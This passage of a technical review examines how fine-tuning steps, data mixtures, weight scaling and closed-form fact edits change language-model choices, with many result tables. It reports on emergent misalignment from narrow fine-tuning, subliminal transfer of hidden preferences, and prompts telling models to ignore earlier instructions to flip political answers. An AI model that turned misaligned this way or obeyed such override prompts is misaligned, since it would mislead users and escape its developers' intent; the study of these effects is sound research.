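The obvious way to vary a steering vector's effect is to change its strength. Fine-tuning can be varied in at least three ways: by changing the number of training steps, the mix of training data, or the factor λ that multiplies the finished weight change. Each has its own response curve. The curves for training steps and λ can differ even when they end at the same model, because training usually follows a curved path through weight space, while λ moves the model along the straight line between the starting and final weights. Changing the data changes where the path ends.

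### Scaling a finished weight change

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested nine values of λ from 0 to 2 on five Qwen base models they had trained on mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates written solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own solutions and receives a reward for correct answers. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics and on seven general tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about choices.

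The values of λ that beat the fully trained model (λ = 1) on both groups of tasks lay below 1 after SFT, so the finished edit was larger than it should have been. After RL they lay above 1, though raising λ further often lowered accuracy in mathematics again. General accuracy fell steadily along the SFT directions but stayed near its original level over a wide range of λ along the RL directions. Each sweep used a single training run and tried several values of λ, so a small gain over λ = 1 could be luck.

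The position of the peak also depends on the size of the edit at λ = 1. The table gives the changes in the fully trained models. The last two columns show how far the next-token predictions moved, measured in hundredths of a nat by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence).

| Model and method | Mathematics (points) | General tasks (points) | Shift in predictions, mathematics | Shift in predictions, general tasks |
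|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | +9.8 | −4.5 | 7.70 | 2.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | +6.5 | +0.2 | 4.06 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | +14.9 | −2.9 | 7.35 | 2.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | +10.0 | +0.7 | 2.66 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | +16.0 | −2.8 | 6.92 | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL | +14.1 | +0.8 | 3.46 | 0.23 |

On the general tasks, SFT moved the predictions roughly 8 to 13 times as far as RL did. For small edits, this divergence, like KL, grows with the square of the edit's size. If this held over the whole range, scaling the SFT change in Qwen3-4B to λ = 0.32 would shift predictions on the general tasks about as much as the full RL change does. The two peaks therefore differ partly because the same λ produces a larger shift with SFT than with RL.

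The direction of the edit also matters. Scaling a small edit multiplies the shifts on general tasks and on mathematics by the same factor, so their ratio does not depend on λ. In Qwen3-4B, the shift on general tasks was 39% of the shift on mathematics after SFT and 11% after RL. The RL edit was more selective, and shrinking the SFT edit would not make it as selective.

Tcheng and Zhu's robot experiments show that the wanted and unwanted effects of an update can respond very differently to λ. One of their RL updates, with 256 adjustable numbers, made the arm carry objects 65 mm higher but lowered its success rate on eight tasks outside the training from 96% to 54%. At λ = 0.6, the arm carried objects 32 mm higher, about half of the full update's gain, and its success rate was 93%, only 7% of the full update's loss.

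Which method has the larger effect can depend on how strongly each update is applied. At full strength, the evolutionary search with 256 numbers raised the carrying height by 5.78 units and RL raised it by 2.93, where one unit is the robot's normal spread in height on a task. When Tcheng and Zhu scaled each update until the success rate on the other tasks was 90%, the evolutionary search raised the height by 0.45 units and RL by 1.65.

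Here too, the same λ gives updates of different sizes for the two methods. Tcheng and Zhu compared them at a norm of 85, which corresponds on average to a λ of about 0.6 for RL and 0.46 for evolutionary search. At that norm, success rates on the other tasks were similar for both methods. RL updates with different numbers of adjustable weights pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.17 for evolutionary search. This may explain why RL made better use of extra weights.

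None of these sweeps found an abrupt change between λ = 0 and λ = 1. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) moved in a straight line from base models to versions trained to follow instructions or to reason. The error in predicting ordinary text rose without a sharp spike along the way, and accuracy on generated answers followed a similar pattern. These results are averages, so individual answers could still have flipped.

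### Changing the make-up of the data

Researchers can also vary the training data in steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They built eleven training sets in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three open-weight base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, on these sets. Their agreement score is the share of answers that match the first group's majority, among those that match either group's.

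When the models directly answered questions that the training had covered in different words, a modest majority in the training data became a larger majority in their answers. One possible reason is that the score was based on each model's top answer. A model that gives one group's answer a probability of 60% on every question will always pick that answer, so a 60–40 split in the data would become 100–0 in its picks. Liu and colleagues checked for this by calculating the score from the full probabilities, and the models still exaggerated the imbalance, so softmax and the choice of the top answer don't fully explain it.

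On questions the training had not covered, the score changed mostly as the first group's share of the data rose from 30% to 70%, then levelled off. When the models reasoned before answering, the score rose almost in a straight line with that share. Within one experiment, the same change in the training data can therefore produce a steep, flattened or nearly straight curve, depending on the question and the form of the answer.

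The training method also changes the curve. Liu and colleagues always began with SFT, and in some runs they continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO), an RL method called GRPO, or both. GRPO samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Runs that ended in GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least. One explanation they offer is that GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the sampled answers are the same. Suppose a model gives the rewarded answer with a probability of 1%, and GRPO samples eight answers. In 92% of cases, none of the eight is the rewarded one, so they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. This kind of training can therefore fail to change a strong preference for reasons unrelated to how steeply the model responds to a change in its weights.

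The starting point matters for the same reason. Liu and colleagues trained eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one again on every mixture. After a second round of SFT, all eleven returned to an even balance when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic. After DPO on balanced data, the models stayed close to their starting points, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach balance. In some GRPO runs, no mixture restored balance. A response curve for the data measured with one starting model and method therefore cannot be assumed to apply to another.

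### Training towards a chosen preference

Fine-tuning is most predictable when it trains the model directly on the preference. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B on target logit gaps rather than examples of good choices. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the gap that an investor with a chosen risk aversion β would have, κ(V_A − V_B), and trained the model to bring its own gap closer to this target. They then estimated β from portfolios the model had not seen.

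When Buchanan and Foster set a target of β = 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, the trained model's β was 0.000087, a miss of 13%. When they set a target of 0.0045, it was 0.004560, a miss of 1.3%. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but given their standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017, both lie outside. The misses are still too small to matter for most purposes. Rewording the prompt had moved the untrained model's β much further, so the larger risk is that the new preference holds only for the format used in training.

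The training also changed κ, which converts utility into logits, and so changed how easily a further edit could flip a choice. For the earlier choice between the cautious portfolio A and the riskier portfolio B, the table shows how often each version would pick A, calculated from the fitted values, with and without an edit that adds 1 to the logit gap.

| Llama 3.1 8B | β | κ | Logit gap | Picks A | Picks A after adding 1 |
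|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0091 | 0.039 | −0.12 | 47% | 71% |
| Trained towards 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.719 | −3.66 | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Trained towards 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.001 | −6.97 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three versions favour B before the edit, and only the first changes its top choice afterwards. A given steering vector may no longer add 1 after training, because training that enlarges every logit gap could also enlarge the vector's effect.

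Reaching the target β is weak evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour. An earlier version of the training also reached β = 0.0001, but the model's odds then shifted strongly when an irrelevant third portfolio was added, and it scored 0.355 on the axiom test for such shifts. Adding penalties for these shifts raised the score to 0.948. Two targets are also too few to trace a response curve. Training towards ten values of β between 0.0001 and 0.0091 would show whether the achieved β follows the target evenly or sticks at some values.

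### Drift without a target

Fine-tuning can change a model's preferences even when the training data are unrelated to them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning five open-weight models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on lists of numbers or worked solutions to school mathematics problems. At fixed points during training, the researchers gave the model 50 prompts such as "What is your favorite animal?" and recorded the probability that its reply would begin with a particular animal.

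In the control runs, the same model had written the training data without any instruction about animals. Some probabilities still rose, some fell, and some spiked and then returned. The average change across models was close to zero, at +0.03 percentage points for the number lists and −0.17 for the mathematics, so the drift had no common direction.

The size of the fluctuations was more regular. An animal's probability fluctuated more during training if it started higher, with a correlation of 0.83 in the mathematics runs and 0.87 in the number runs. According to the fitted lines, an animal that started 20 points higher typically fluctuated by about 1.5 points more in the mathematics runs and 0.3 points more in the number runs. Both correlations concern the amount of movement, so they do not mean that training made popular animals more popular.

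Yanagisawa and colleagues conclude that a high starting probability predicts instability. Softmax alone would produce much of this pattern, because its curve is steeper at 20% than at 1%. If training shifts the log odds of every animal by 0.1, an animal at 1% moves by 0.1 percentage points and one at 20% moves by 1.6. The second animal looks sixteen times less stable, although the change inside the model is the same. Plotting log odds instead of probabilities would show whether favoured answers are less stable than others.

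The drift matters mostly as a baseline for the main experiment. In that experiment, a system prompt told the model that wrote the training data to love a certain animal, and the researchers removed every example that mentioned the animal. Models trained on the remaining data often still picked up the preference, an effect known as subliminal learning. The animal's average probability rose by 3.3 points in the mathematics runs and by 13.3 points in Gemma-3-4B. It often spiked or reversed direction during training, so the result depended on when the researchers measured it. A change of one or two points could easily be ordinary drift.

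The language a model answered in changed much faster. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on mathematics solutions written in French, the share of English questions that it answered in French rose from 5.5% to over 90% within 100 steps. A penalty on KL divergence from the original model, applied only during the first of three passes through the data, kept the average share over the whole run at 7.3%. Accuracy in mathematics was 56.4%, against 59.1% without the penalty. Applying the same penalty only during the last pass gave an average of 39.1% French and an accuracy of 42.0%. The two averages are not quite comparable, because the second includes the early steps, which had no penalty. The difference in accuracy is not affected by this problem, and it suggests that the order of training matters as well as the amount.

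### Same choices, different sensitivity

If order matters, two models could make the same choices but react differently to the next edit. Liu and colleagues tested this with versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose political preferences they had set in one stage of training and then kept or changed in later stages. They tried to push each version towards the other party in five ways. The first two were prompts, one attributing the opposing answer to a source and the other telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and select that answer. The third used a steering vector, the fourth scaled down the weight change from the last stage of training, and the fifth fine-tuned the model further on the opposing answers.

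The flip rate is the share of answers that switch from the preferred party's majority view to the other party's. The table gives the average flip rates for models trained in two stages.

| Preference after first stage → last stage | Attributed answer | Instruction to override | Steering vector | Last weight change scaled down | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral → Democratic | 9% | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
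| Democratic → Democratic | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican → Democratic | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |
| Neutral → Republican | 2% | 10% | 16% | 11% | 36% |
| Republican → Republican | 0% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic → Republican | 2% | 6% | 23% | 48% | 35% |

The models in the first three rows all ended with a Democratic preference, but the same kind of steering flipped 30%, 8% and 5% of their answers. Models that started out neutral were usually the easiest to flip with prompts or steering. In the last row, however, steering flipped 23% of answers, compared with 16% in the row for neutral starts.

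The ranking of models by stability also changes with the method used to shift their answers, so no single number would describe how stable a preference is. Models that went from Republican to Democratic resisted prompts and steering better than any other Democratic group, but fine-tuning changed them the most. After three stages of training, further fine-tuning flipped 83% of their answers, compared with 28% for models that had been Democratic from the start.

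Some of this is expected from the test's design. If the last stage turned a Republican model into a Democratic one, scaling that stage down brings some Republican answers back. Further fine-tuning gives more informative results because it does not simply undo the last stage.

The models in a group of rows also had different preferences. Liu and colleagues called a model Democratic if its agreement score was above 0.6, which includes both mild and extreme partisans. The models' logit gaps may differ too, which could explain why one group flips more than another under a given method. Unequal gaps explain the models that changed sides less well, because small gaps should have made those models easy to flip with prompts too.

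Two models with equal logit gaps can still differ in how sensitive their choices are to an edit. Suppose both favour an answer by a gap of 2, and so give it the same probability, but each unit of dose lowers the gap by 0.5 in the first model and by 4 in the second. The first model's choice flips at a dose of 4 and the second's at 0.5. The probabilities before an edit give the height of the response curve at zero dose but not its slope, so a developer has to apply an edit to measure the slope.

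### The dispute over sudden misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of an apparent jump during fine-tuning. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 run that Schreiber and Goldstein tracked, alignment scores barely moved for eight steps and then dropped. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work. They also found that a much smaller edit, a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, is enough to cause emergent misalignment. Because this adapter writes along only one direction, researchers can watch that direction turn during training.

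*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues identified a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime. If the adapter's direction turns abruptly just as the behaviour changes, the jump in behaviour has a visible cause inside the model and is harder to dismiss as an effect of the grading.

Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one, and trained the model in three phases, either bad–good–bad or good–bad–good. They tested adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. During training, they sampled 50 replies to each of eight harmless questions, and another model graded each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

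The misalignment appeared again soon after the bad data began, and good behaviour returned even faster. Forty safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and a second round of bad data did not bring it back. The return to safe behaviour therefore looked abrupt and hard to reverse.

Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length, the near-instant recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of bad data made the model misaligned again. Forty long answers contain far more text than forty short ones, so the number of examples had been a poor measure of how much safe data the model was trained on. It is unclear whether the extra text or the change in style caused the effect.

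Rao and colleagues also looked for the turn inside the adapter. For each step t, they took the adapter's vector five steps earlier and five steps later, subtracted the vector at step t from both, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two differences. A value of −1 means the vector is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed direction. In the first bad phase, the similarity spiked at about step 200. The behaviour changed in later phases too, but the spike did not return. Instead, the similarity rose and fell throughout training, with larger swings in each new phase. The size of the gradients showed no clear spike except one near step 200, which they regard as spurious.

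This is good evidence against treating the spike as a general warning sign. It is weaker evidence against a sharp onset, because length explains the fast recovery but not the first appearance of misalignment, which also came quickly in these runs. The experiments cover one model and mainly one dataset. Rao and colleagues also compare the spike in the rank-1 adapter with a misalignment curve labeled as coming from the rank-32 runs, so the lack of a match may be weaker evidence than it seems.

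Other work suggests that the shape of the curve depends heavily on the training setup. *Evil Spectra* (2026) compared several Qwen3 models, datasets, batch sizes and optimisers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes). The choice of optimiser had the largest effect, with misalignment rates varying sevenfold, while model size had almost none. Jason, one of the paper's authors, explains in a summary on the forum LessWrong that alignment suffered more when the optimiser concentrated the LoRA update in fewer directions. Spreading the update more evenly reduced the harm.

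The Frobenius norm would not reflect this difference. A weight change of norm 10 along a single direction can stretch an input by a factor of 10, while a change of the same norm spread evenly over 25 directions can stretch an input by at most a factor of 2. Two runs with the same data, number of steps and norm can therefore differ in how strongly they affect the layers that follow. A threshold at step 200 depends on the optimiser and its settings as much as on the model.

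Finer tracking suggests a more gradual change, but the evidence is not conclusive. *Emergent Misalignment*, a paper on the evolution of misaligned traits during training, tested Qwen2.5-7B at every checkpoint. On harmful medical data, made-up facts increased first, and malicious answers followed about 18 to 22 checkpoints later. On faulty mathematics data, made-up facts increased but malicious answers did not. The paper describes this as gradual change with early warning signs. But each trait could still have risen suddenly at a different time, and the paper reports that the first one spikes.

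Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a possible reason why training leads to broad misalignment. They found that models can learn to give bad advice in only one field if a KL penalty holds the rest of their behaviour in place, but the broadly misaligned solution fits the training data better and is more robust to perturbation. This doesn't show how abruptly models become broadly misaligned.

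### How a cut-off creates a jump

Rao and colleagues count replies that score below 30, as did the work they tried to reproduce. Such a count can make a steady decline look like a jump. Suppose the average alignment score falls by 10 points every 100 steps, and the scores of individual replies form a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 10.

| Step | Average score | Share below 30 | Share below 50 |
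|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 100 | 50 | 2% | 50% |
| 200 | 40 | 16% | 84% |
| 300 | 30 | 50% | 98% |
| 400 | 20 | 84% | 99.9% |

The average falls in a straight line. The share of replies below 30 hardly changes for the first 100 steps, then rises 34 percentage points in each of the last two intervals. Someone who saw only that column might report that misalignment emerged after step 200. With a cut-off of 50, the share would change most sharply between steps 0 and 200, even though the replies are the same.

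This happens because, when the average falls by one point, the share below the cut-off rises by the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. At an average of 30, the rise is about 4 percentage points. At an average of 60, it is about 0.04 percentage points, or 90 times less. A narrower spread makes the rise steeper. With a standard deviation of 3, the share goes from 16% to 84% as the average falls from 33 to 27. The same arithmetic turns a steadily changing logit gap into an S-shaped probability, with temperature in place of the spread of the scores.

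The cut-off does no harm if the scores form two separate groups. Suppose that every reply scores either 90 or 10. The share below 30 is then the share of bad replies, and any change in it changes the average score in exact proportion, so a jump in one would also appear in the other. Researchers can tell whether there are one or two groups by plotting all the scores at each checkpoint. A single group appears as one hump that slides downwards, while two groups appear as separate humps, one shrinking as the other grows.

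Only coherent replies count, so if further training makes the misaligned replies less coherent, measured misalignment can fall even though the model is no safer. There are also only eight questions, so a switch on one of them moves the total by 12.5 points.

A cut-off cannot explain every reported jump. In the DeepSeek run, the scores themselves fell sharply, before anyone applied a cut-off. In such cases, the more likely explanation is the horizontal axis, which counts training steps.

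### What would still count as a real jump

A convincing test would use a measure with no threshold, such as the gap between the log probabilities of a fixed harmful reply and a fixed harmless one. The researcher would calculate this gap for each question separately, at every training step near the suspected jump, and plot it against how far the weights have moved from their starting values. This would remove the threshold, the judge, the sampling error and the effect of the learning rate.

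Scaling can then show what happens between two neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose the gap goes from −3 to +3 between steps 40 and 41. The researcher multiplies the weight change from that step by values of λ from 0 to 1 and measures the gap at each. If the gap climbs evenly, the model responded smoothly to an unusually large training step. If most of the climb happens between λ = 0.50 and λ = 0.52, the model has a steep border there, and a tiny edit near it would change the model's behaviour.

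The border should also reappear when the researcher repeats the training with another random seed, another optimiser, and good and bad answers of equal length. It may appear at a different step, but if the model's outputs on unrelated prompts have changed by a similar amount at that point, the border is probably a property of the model and the data. A border that moves or disappears with each new setting is a product of the particular training run.

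## Edits to single facts and their side effects

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights over many small steps. A closed-form edit instead calculates the change from a formula, usually to replace one fact without changing anything else. How smoothly the model's choices follow such edits depends on how far each change spreads to other facts and how the damage grows as edits accumulate.

### Rewriting one association

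ROME, the 2022 method from the first section, treats one matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a memory that maps a subject's key k to a stored value Wk. An earlier matrix in the same layer computes the key from the residual stream, and ROME leaves that matrix unchanged.

The method looks for a change Δ that gives k a new value v and otherwise disturbs the layer as little as possible. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, write this as a constrained problem:

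minimise the average of |Δx|² over ordinary keys x, subject to Δk = r, where r = v − Wk.

If C is the average of xxᵀ, the quantity to minimise is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ, subject to Δk = r. At the minimum, ΔC equals mkᵀ for some vector m, so Δ = m(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The constraint then sets m to r/(kᵀC⁻¹k), which gives the rank-one formula from the first section.

Suppose keys have only two entries, which vary independently around zero with average squares of 9 and 1, and k = (1, 1). Without C, the edit would shift the output by 0.5r for both the key (1, 0) and the key (0, 1). With C, the shifts are 0.1r and 0.9r, respectively. The average squared disturbance falls from 2.5|r|² to 0.9|r|², but only because the formula moves the disturbance from common directions to rare ones. An edit with a small average effect can therefore still change an unusual fact a lot.

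MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, writes many facts at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, give a general form of its update:

Δ = c₁RKᵀ(c₁KKᵀ + c₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K are the keys of the new facts, the columns of R are the required changes in value, and the columns of K₀ are keys whose outputs should stay the same. The weights c₁ and c₂ set the balance between the two aims. The formula approaches exact insertion, as in ROME, as c₁ grows, and approaches AlphaEdit, a newer method that allows only changes with practically no effect on the outputs for K₀, as c₂ grows.

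MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, for example layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B. It first computes how much the stream should change at the last of these layers. The first layer supplies a fifth of that change, the next a quarter of what remains, and so on, until the last supplies the rest. Each matrix changes less than it would if it carried the whole edit.

### Intended changes and ripple effects

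Researchers usually score an edit in three ways. Success is how often the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, generalisation is how often it does so when the prompt is reworded, and locality is how often its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. Most tests check only the most likely token, so if the probability of an unrelated answer falls from 95% to 55%, the locality score does not change because that answer is still the most likely one.

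Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, describe the edited model's knowledge as

F′ = F + ΔF + R(ΔF),

where F is the original set of facts, ΔF is the intended change and R(ΔF) is the ripple effect, meaning every other change that the edit causes. Ripples can affect other facts about the same subject or facts that merely have similar representations inside the model.

Some side effects are desirable. For example, a model edited to name a new US president should also update its answer about the first lady. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that MEMIT achieved 99.8% edit success in Llama 3 8B but only 18.6% accuracy on facts that follow logically from the edits. When the researchers derived those facts and edited them too, accuracy on them rose to 58.7%, while edit success fell to 90.0%. The initial accuracy was low partly because a test question may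 depend on a linking fact that the model never learned.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both kinds of ripple in GPT-J, an older open-weight model. Averaged over five editing methods, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, and the model went from right to wrong on 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. The loss rate among facts the model knew before the edit was at least as high, because the 64.7% is a share of all nearby facts, including those it already got wrong. AlphaEdit had the highest loss, at 71.2%, although it is designed to protect existing knowledge. Losses were higher where the facts to be preserved had more similar keys.

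### Predicting which facts will change

Testing an edit on a few nearby facts can miss changes it causes elsewhere. Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts and linked those with similar representations. One cluster in GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. Testing only other facts about the edited subject would miss most of a cluster like this. Random sampling needs many prompts to find rare changes. If an edit changed 1% of the collection, or about 114 facts, ten random prompts would miss all of them 90% of the time.

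Baser and colleagues' method, CLaRE, predicts an edit's side effects before anyone edits the model. It records the residual stream at the last token of each fact's subject, about a third of the way through the network, and calculates the cosine similarity between the recordings for two facts. To test it, they edited one fact in each of 1,000 pairs and measured how much the logits and the log probability of the other fact's answer changed. Across three open-weight models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and these changes was 0.70 to 0.92. An earlier method based on gradients had correlations of 0.31 to 0.69.

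These correlations may be higher than they would be for randomly chosen facts. Baser and colleagues selected pairs to cover a wide range of logit changes, which tends to raise a correlation. The correlations for Llama 3 are also lower in a separate layer-by-layer analysis (0.62 to 0.71) than in the main comparison (0.80 to 0.88).

Answers hardly changed when the similarity between facts was below about 0.7, and the changes grew sharply above it. Because this threshold is in similarity rather than edit strength, it does not show that a fact's answer jumps as an edit grows stronger. At the edited layer, the ROME formula makes the shift for any given key exactly proportional to the size of the edit.

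High similarity also doesn't guarantee a large change. After an edit changed Denmark's capital to London, the log probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital changed by only 0.07, although the two facts had a similarity of 0.88. Baser and colleagues also count a change of 2.12 for another pair as minimal, but that is a factor of about eight in probability. A decrease of that size would lower an answer's probability from 90% to 11%.

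### Drift in the output distribution

KL divergence can detect changes that leave the top answer in place. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) used it in *KLOD* to compare editing methods after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. KLOD is a form of fine-tuning, not a closed-form method. It raises the new answer's probability only to a chosen target, normally 85%. It penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other tokens and in the model's predictions within the prompt.

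In the table, the general skills score is an average over five benchmarks, and KL is the divergence, in nats per token, on answers to unrelated prompts. LocFT-BF and OVERTONE are fine-tuning methods without KLOD's penalties.

| Method | Success | Locality | General skills | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.9% | 100% | 62.1 | 0 |
| ROME | 15.4% | 1.0% | 17.5 | 13.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 15.8% | 25.5 | 4.8 |
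| UltraEdit | 35.9% | 6.4% | 60.8 | 4.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 | 10.1 |
| OVERTONE | 99.8% | 1.8% | 42.5 | 9.7 |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 44.8% | 60.8 | 1.1 |

Methods with less drift mostly had higher locality. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.89 here and −0.83 in the equivalent results for Qwen2.5-7B, though six methods are too few to estimate it precisely. Testing general skills is a poor substitute for measuring drift or locality, since UltraEdit kept almost all of those skills while changing more than 90% of the unrelated answers. Even KLOD's drift of 1.1 nats is large, because it means the tokens the original model would have written became about a third as likely on average.

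KLOD's target probability controls the strength of the edit. Success was low with targets below 40%, and most edits succeeded with targets above 50%. This threshold comes at least partly from the scoring, because a token with more than half the probability is always the top token. The trade-off between generalisation and locality continued above the threshold, where raising the target from 85% to practically 100% increased generalisation from 47% to 62% and reduced locality from 45% to 19%.

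### From one edit to thousands

Over a series of edits, some methods fail suddenly and others decline slowly. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), ROME's locality and its retention of earlier edits both fell to zero within 25 edits, in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J. MEMIT did not fail in the same test on GPT-J, but it eventually failed in longer runs on other models.

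| Method and model | Course of the decline | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | Collapses at about 400 edits | Liu, Zhu and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | Collapses at about 4,000 edits | Liu, Zhu and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | Fails after about 2,000 edits | Liu, Liu and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | Success of 88% at 1,000 edits and 0% at 3,000 | Jeong and colleagues |
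| Batch-equivalent MEMIT, Qwen3-8B | Success of 98.8% at 1,000 edits, 95.7% at 5,000 and 91.3% at 10,000 | Liu, Liu and colleagues |
| KLOD, Llama 3 8B | Locality above 85% at 3,000 edits and about 60% at 150,000 | Jeong and colleagues |

The point of collapse depends on the set-up as well as the method. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, Jeong and colleagues measured 43% success for AlphaEdit after 3,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, made in batches of 100. Liu, Zhu and colleagues made 19,086 edits one at a time with the same method and still measured 97% success.

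Growth in the weights explains much of the sudden failure. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* that a run of edits to GPT-2 XL increased the norm of the edited matrix by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT. Ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), the norm of one GPT-J layer grew from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 edits.

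Liu, Zhu and colleagues show how this growth feeds on itself. If C is the identity matrix, expanding the squared norm of W + Δ gives

|W_new|² = |W_old|² + (|v_new|² − |v_old|²)/|k|².

The norm therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In the experiments, larger weights also caused the optimiser to produce longer new values, so each edit made the next one bigger and the norm grew roughly exponentially. If every edit adds 1% to the squared norm, for example, the fourth hundred edits add about twenty times as much as the first hundred. A plot of performance against the number of edits can then show a sudden drop even if the model responds smoothly to the size of the weight change.

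This seems to conflict with a theorem by Liu, Liu and colleagues, which says the growth is at most linear for methods that ignore earlier edits, such as MEMIT, and at most logarithmic for methods that account for them, such as AlphaEdit. But the theorem assumes a fixed limit on the change in value that each edit requires, and the feedback breaks that assumption. In the group's own runs, the growth became explosive at around 6,000 edits for a version of MEMIT that accounted for earlier edits, just as its accuracy fell sharply.

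An experiment by Liu, Zhu and colleagues gives stronger evidence than this coincidence. When they rescaled every new value to a fixed length, MEMIT lasted 1,500 edits before collapsing instead of 400, and AlphaEdit lasted more than 21,000 instead of 4,000. MEMIT still collapsed, so growth in the weights isn't the only cause. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that collapse can also come from small edits that cause large relative distortions in directions where the model's own signals are weak.

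The methods that decline gradually work on all the edits together, or do something equivalent. KLOD trains on the whole set in repeated passes, so its results do not show what happens when facts arrive one by one. Batch-equivalent MEMIT does accept facts one by one. It calculates each required change from the original weights, which breaks the feedback, and updates W so that the result matches a single joint edit. Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% on a test of general knowledge after both 1,000 and 5,000 of these edits. But a slow decline can follow large early damage. Locality on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, had already fallen to 11.3% at 1,000 edits and was 9.9% at 5,000.

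A two-option score can also hide a model's collapse. After all 20,877 CounterFact edits, MEMIT still had a success score of 51% in Llama 3 8B. That score measures only how often the new answer is more likely than the old one, so a broken model gets about half of the cases right by chance. On ZsRE, where the model has to produce the answer, MEMIT's success was 1%. Experiments on forced choices between A and B could miss a collapse for the same reason.

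### Realistic answers and working code

Standard tests can also exaggerate how well a single edit works. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits to Llama 2 7B on questions the model had answered wrongly before editing. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in standard tests. The average includes a method that scored 1.2%, while ROME and MEMIT reached 58.5% and 55.2%.

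Standard tests of edits feed the model the correct earlier words of an answer and ignore anything it writes past the answer's expected length. When Yang and colleagues let an edited Llama 3 8B write until it stopped on its own, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%, because the model often repeated itself or added false statements. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, the average success rate across all methods was about 10%, and ROME and MEMIT scored at most 0.2% in every model.

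Code is another hard test, since one wrong token can break a program. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) edited three code models to teach them about changes to Python functions. They measured how often at least one of five attempts at a task passed all its tests. On tasks that used only unchanged functions, a single ROME edit lowered this score from 1.00 to between 0.36 and 0.75. The score also fell with GRACE, which leaves the original weights alone, to between 0.83 and 0.93, so part of the drop may come from repeating the test rather than from the edit. When edits accumulated, scores fell to nearly zero for most combinations of method and model.

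The model sometimes passed the tests even though the edit had not worked. After constrained fine-tuning, CodeLlama solved 40% of one set of tasks that called for a changed function, but it used that function correctly in only 17% of the tasks and worked around it in the other 23%.

### The missing test on choices

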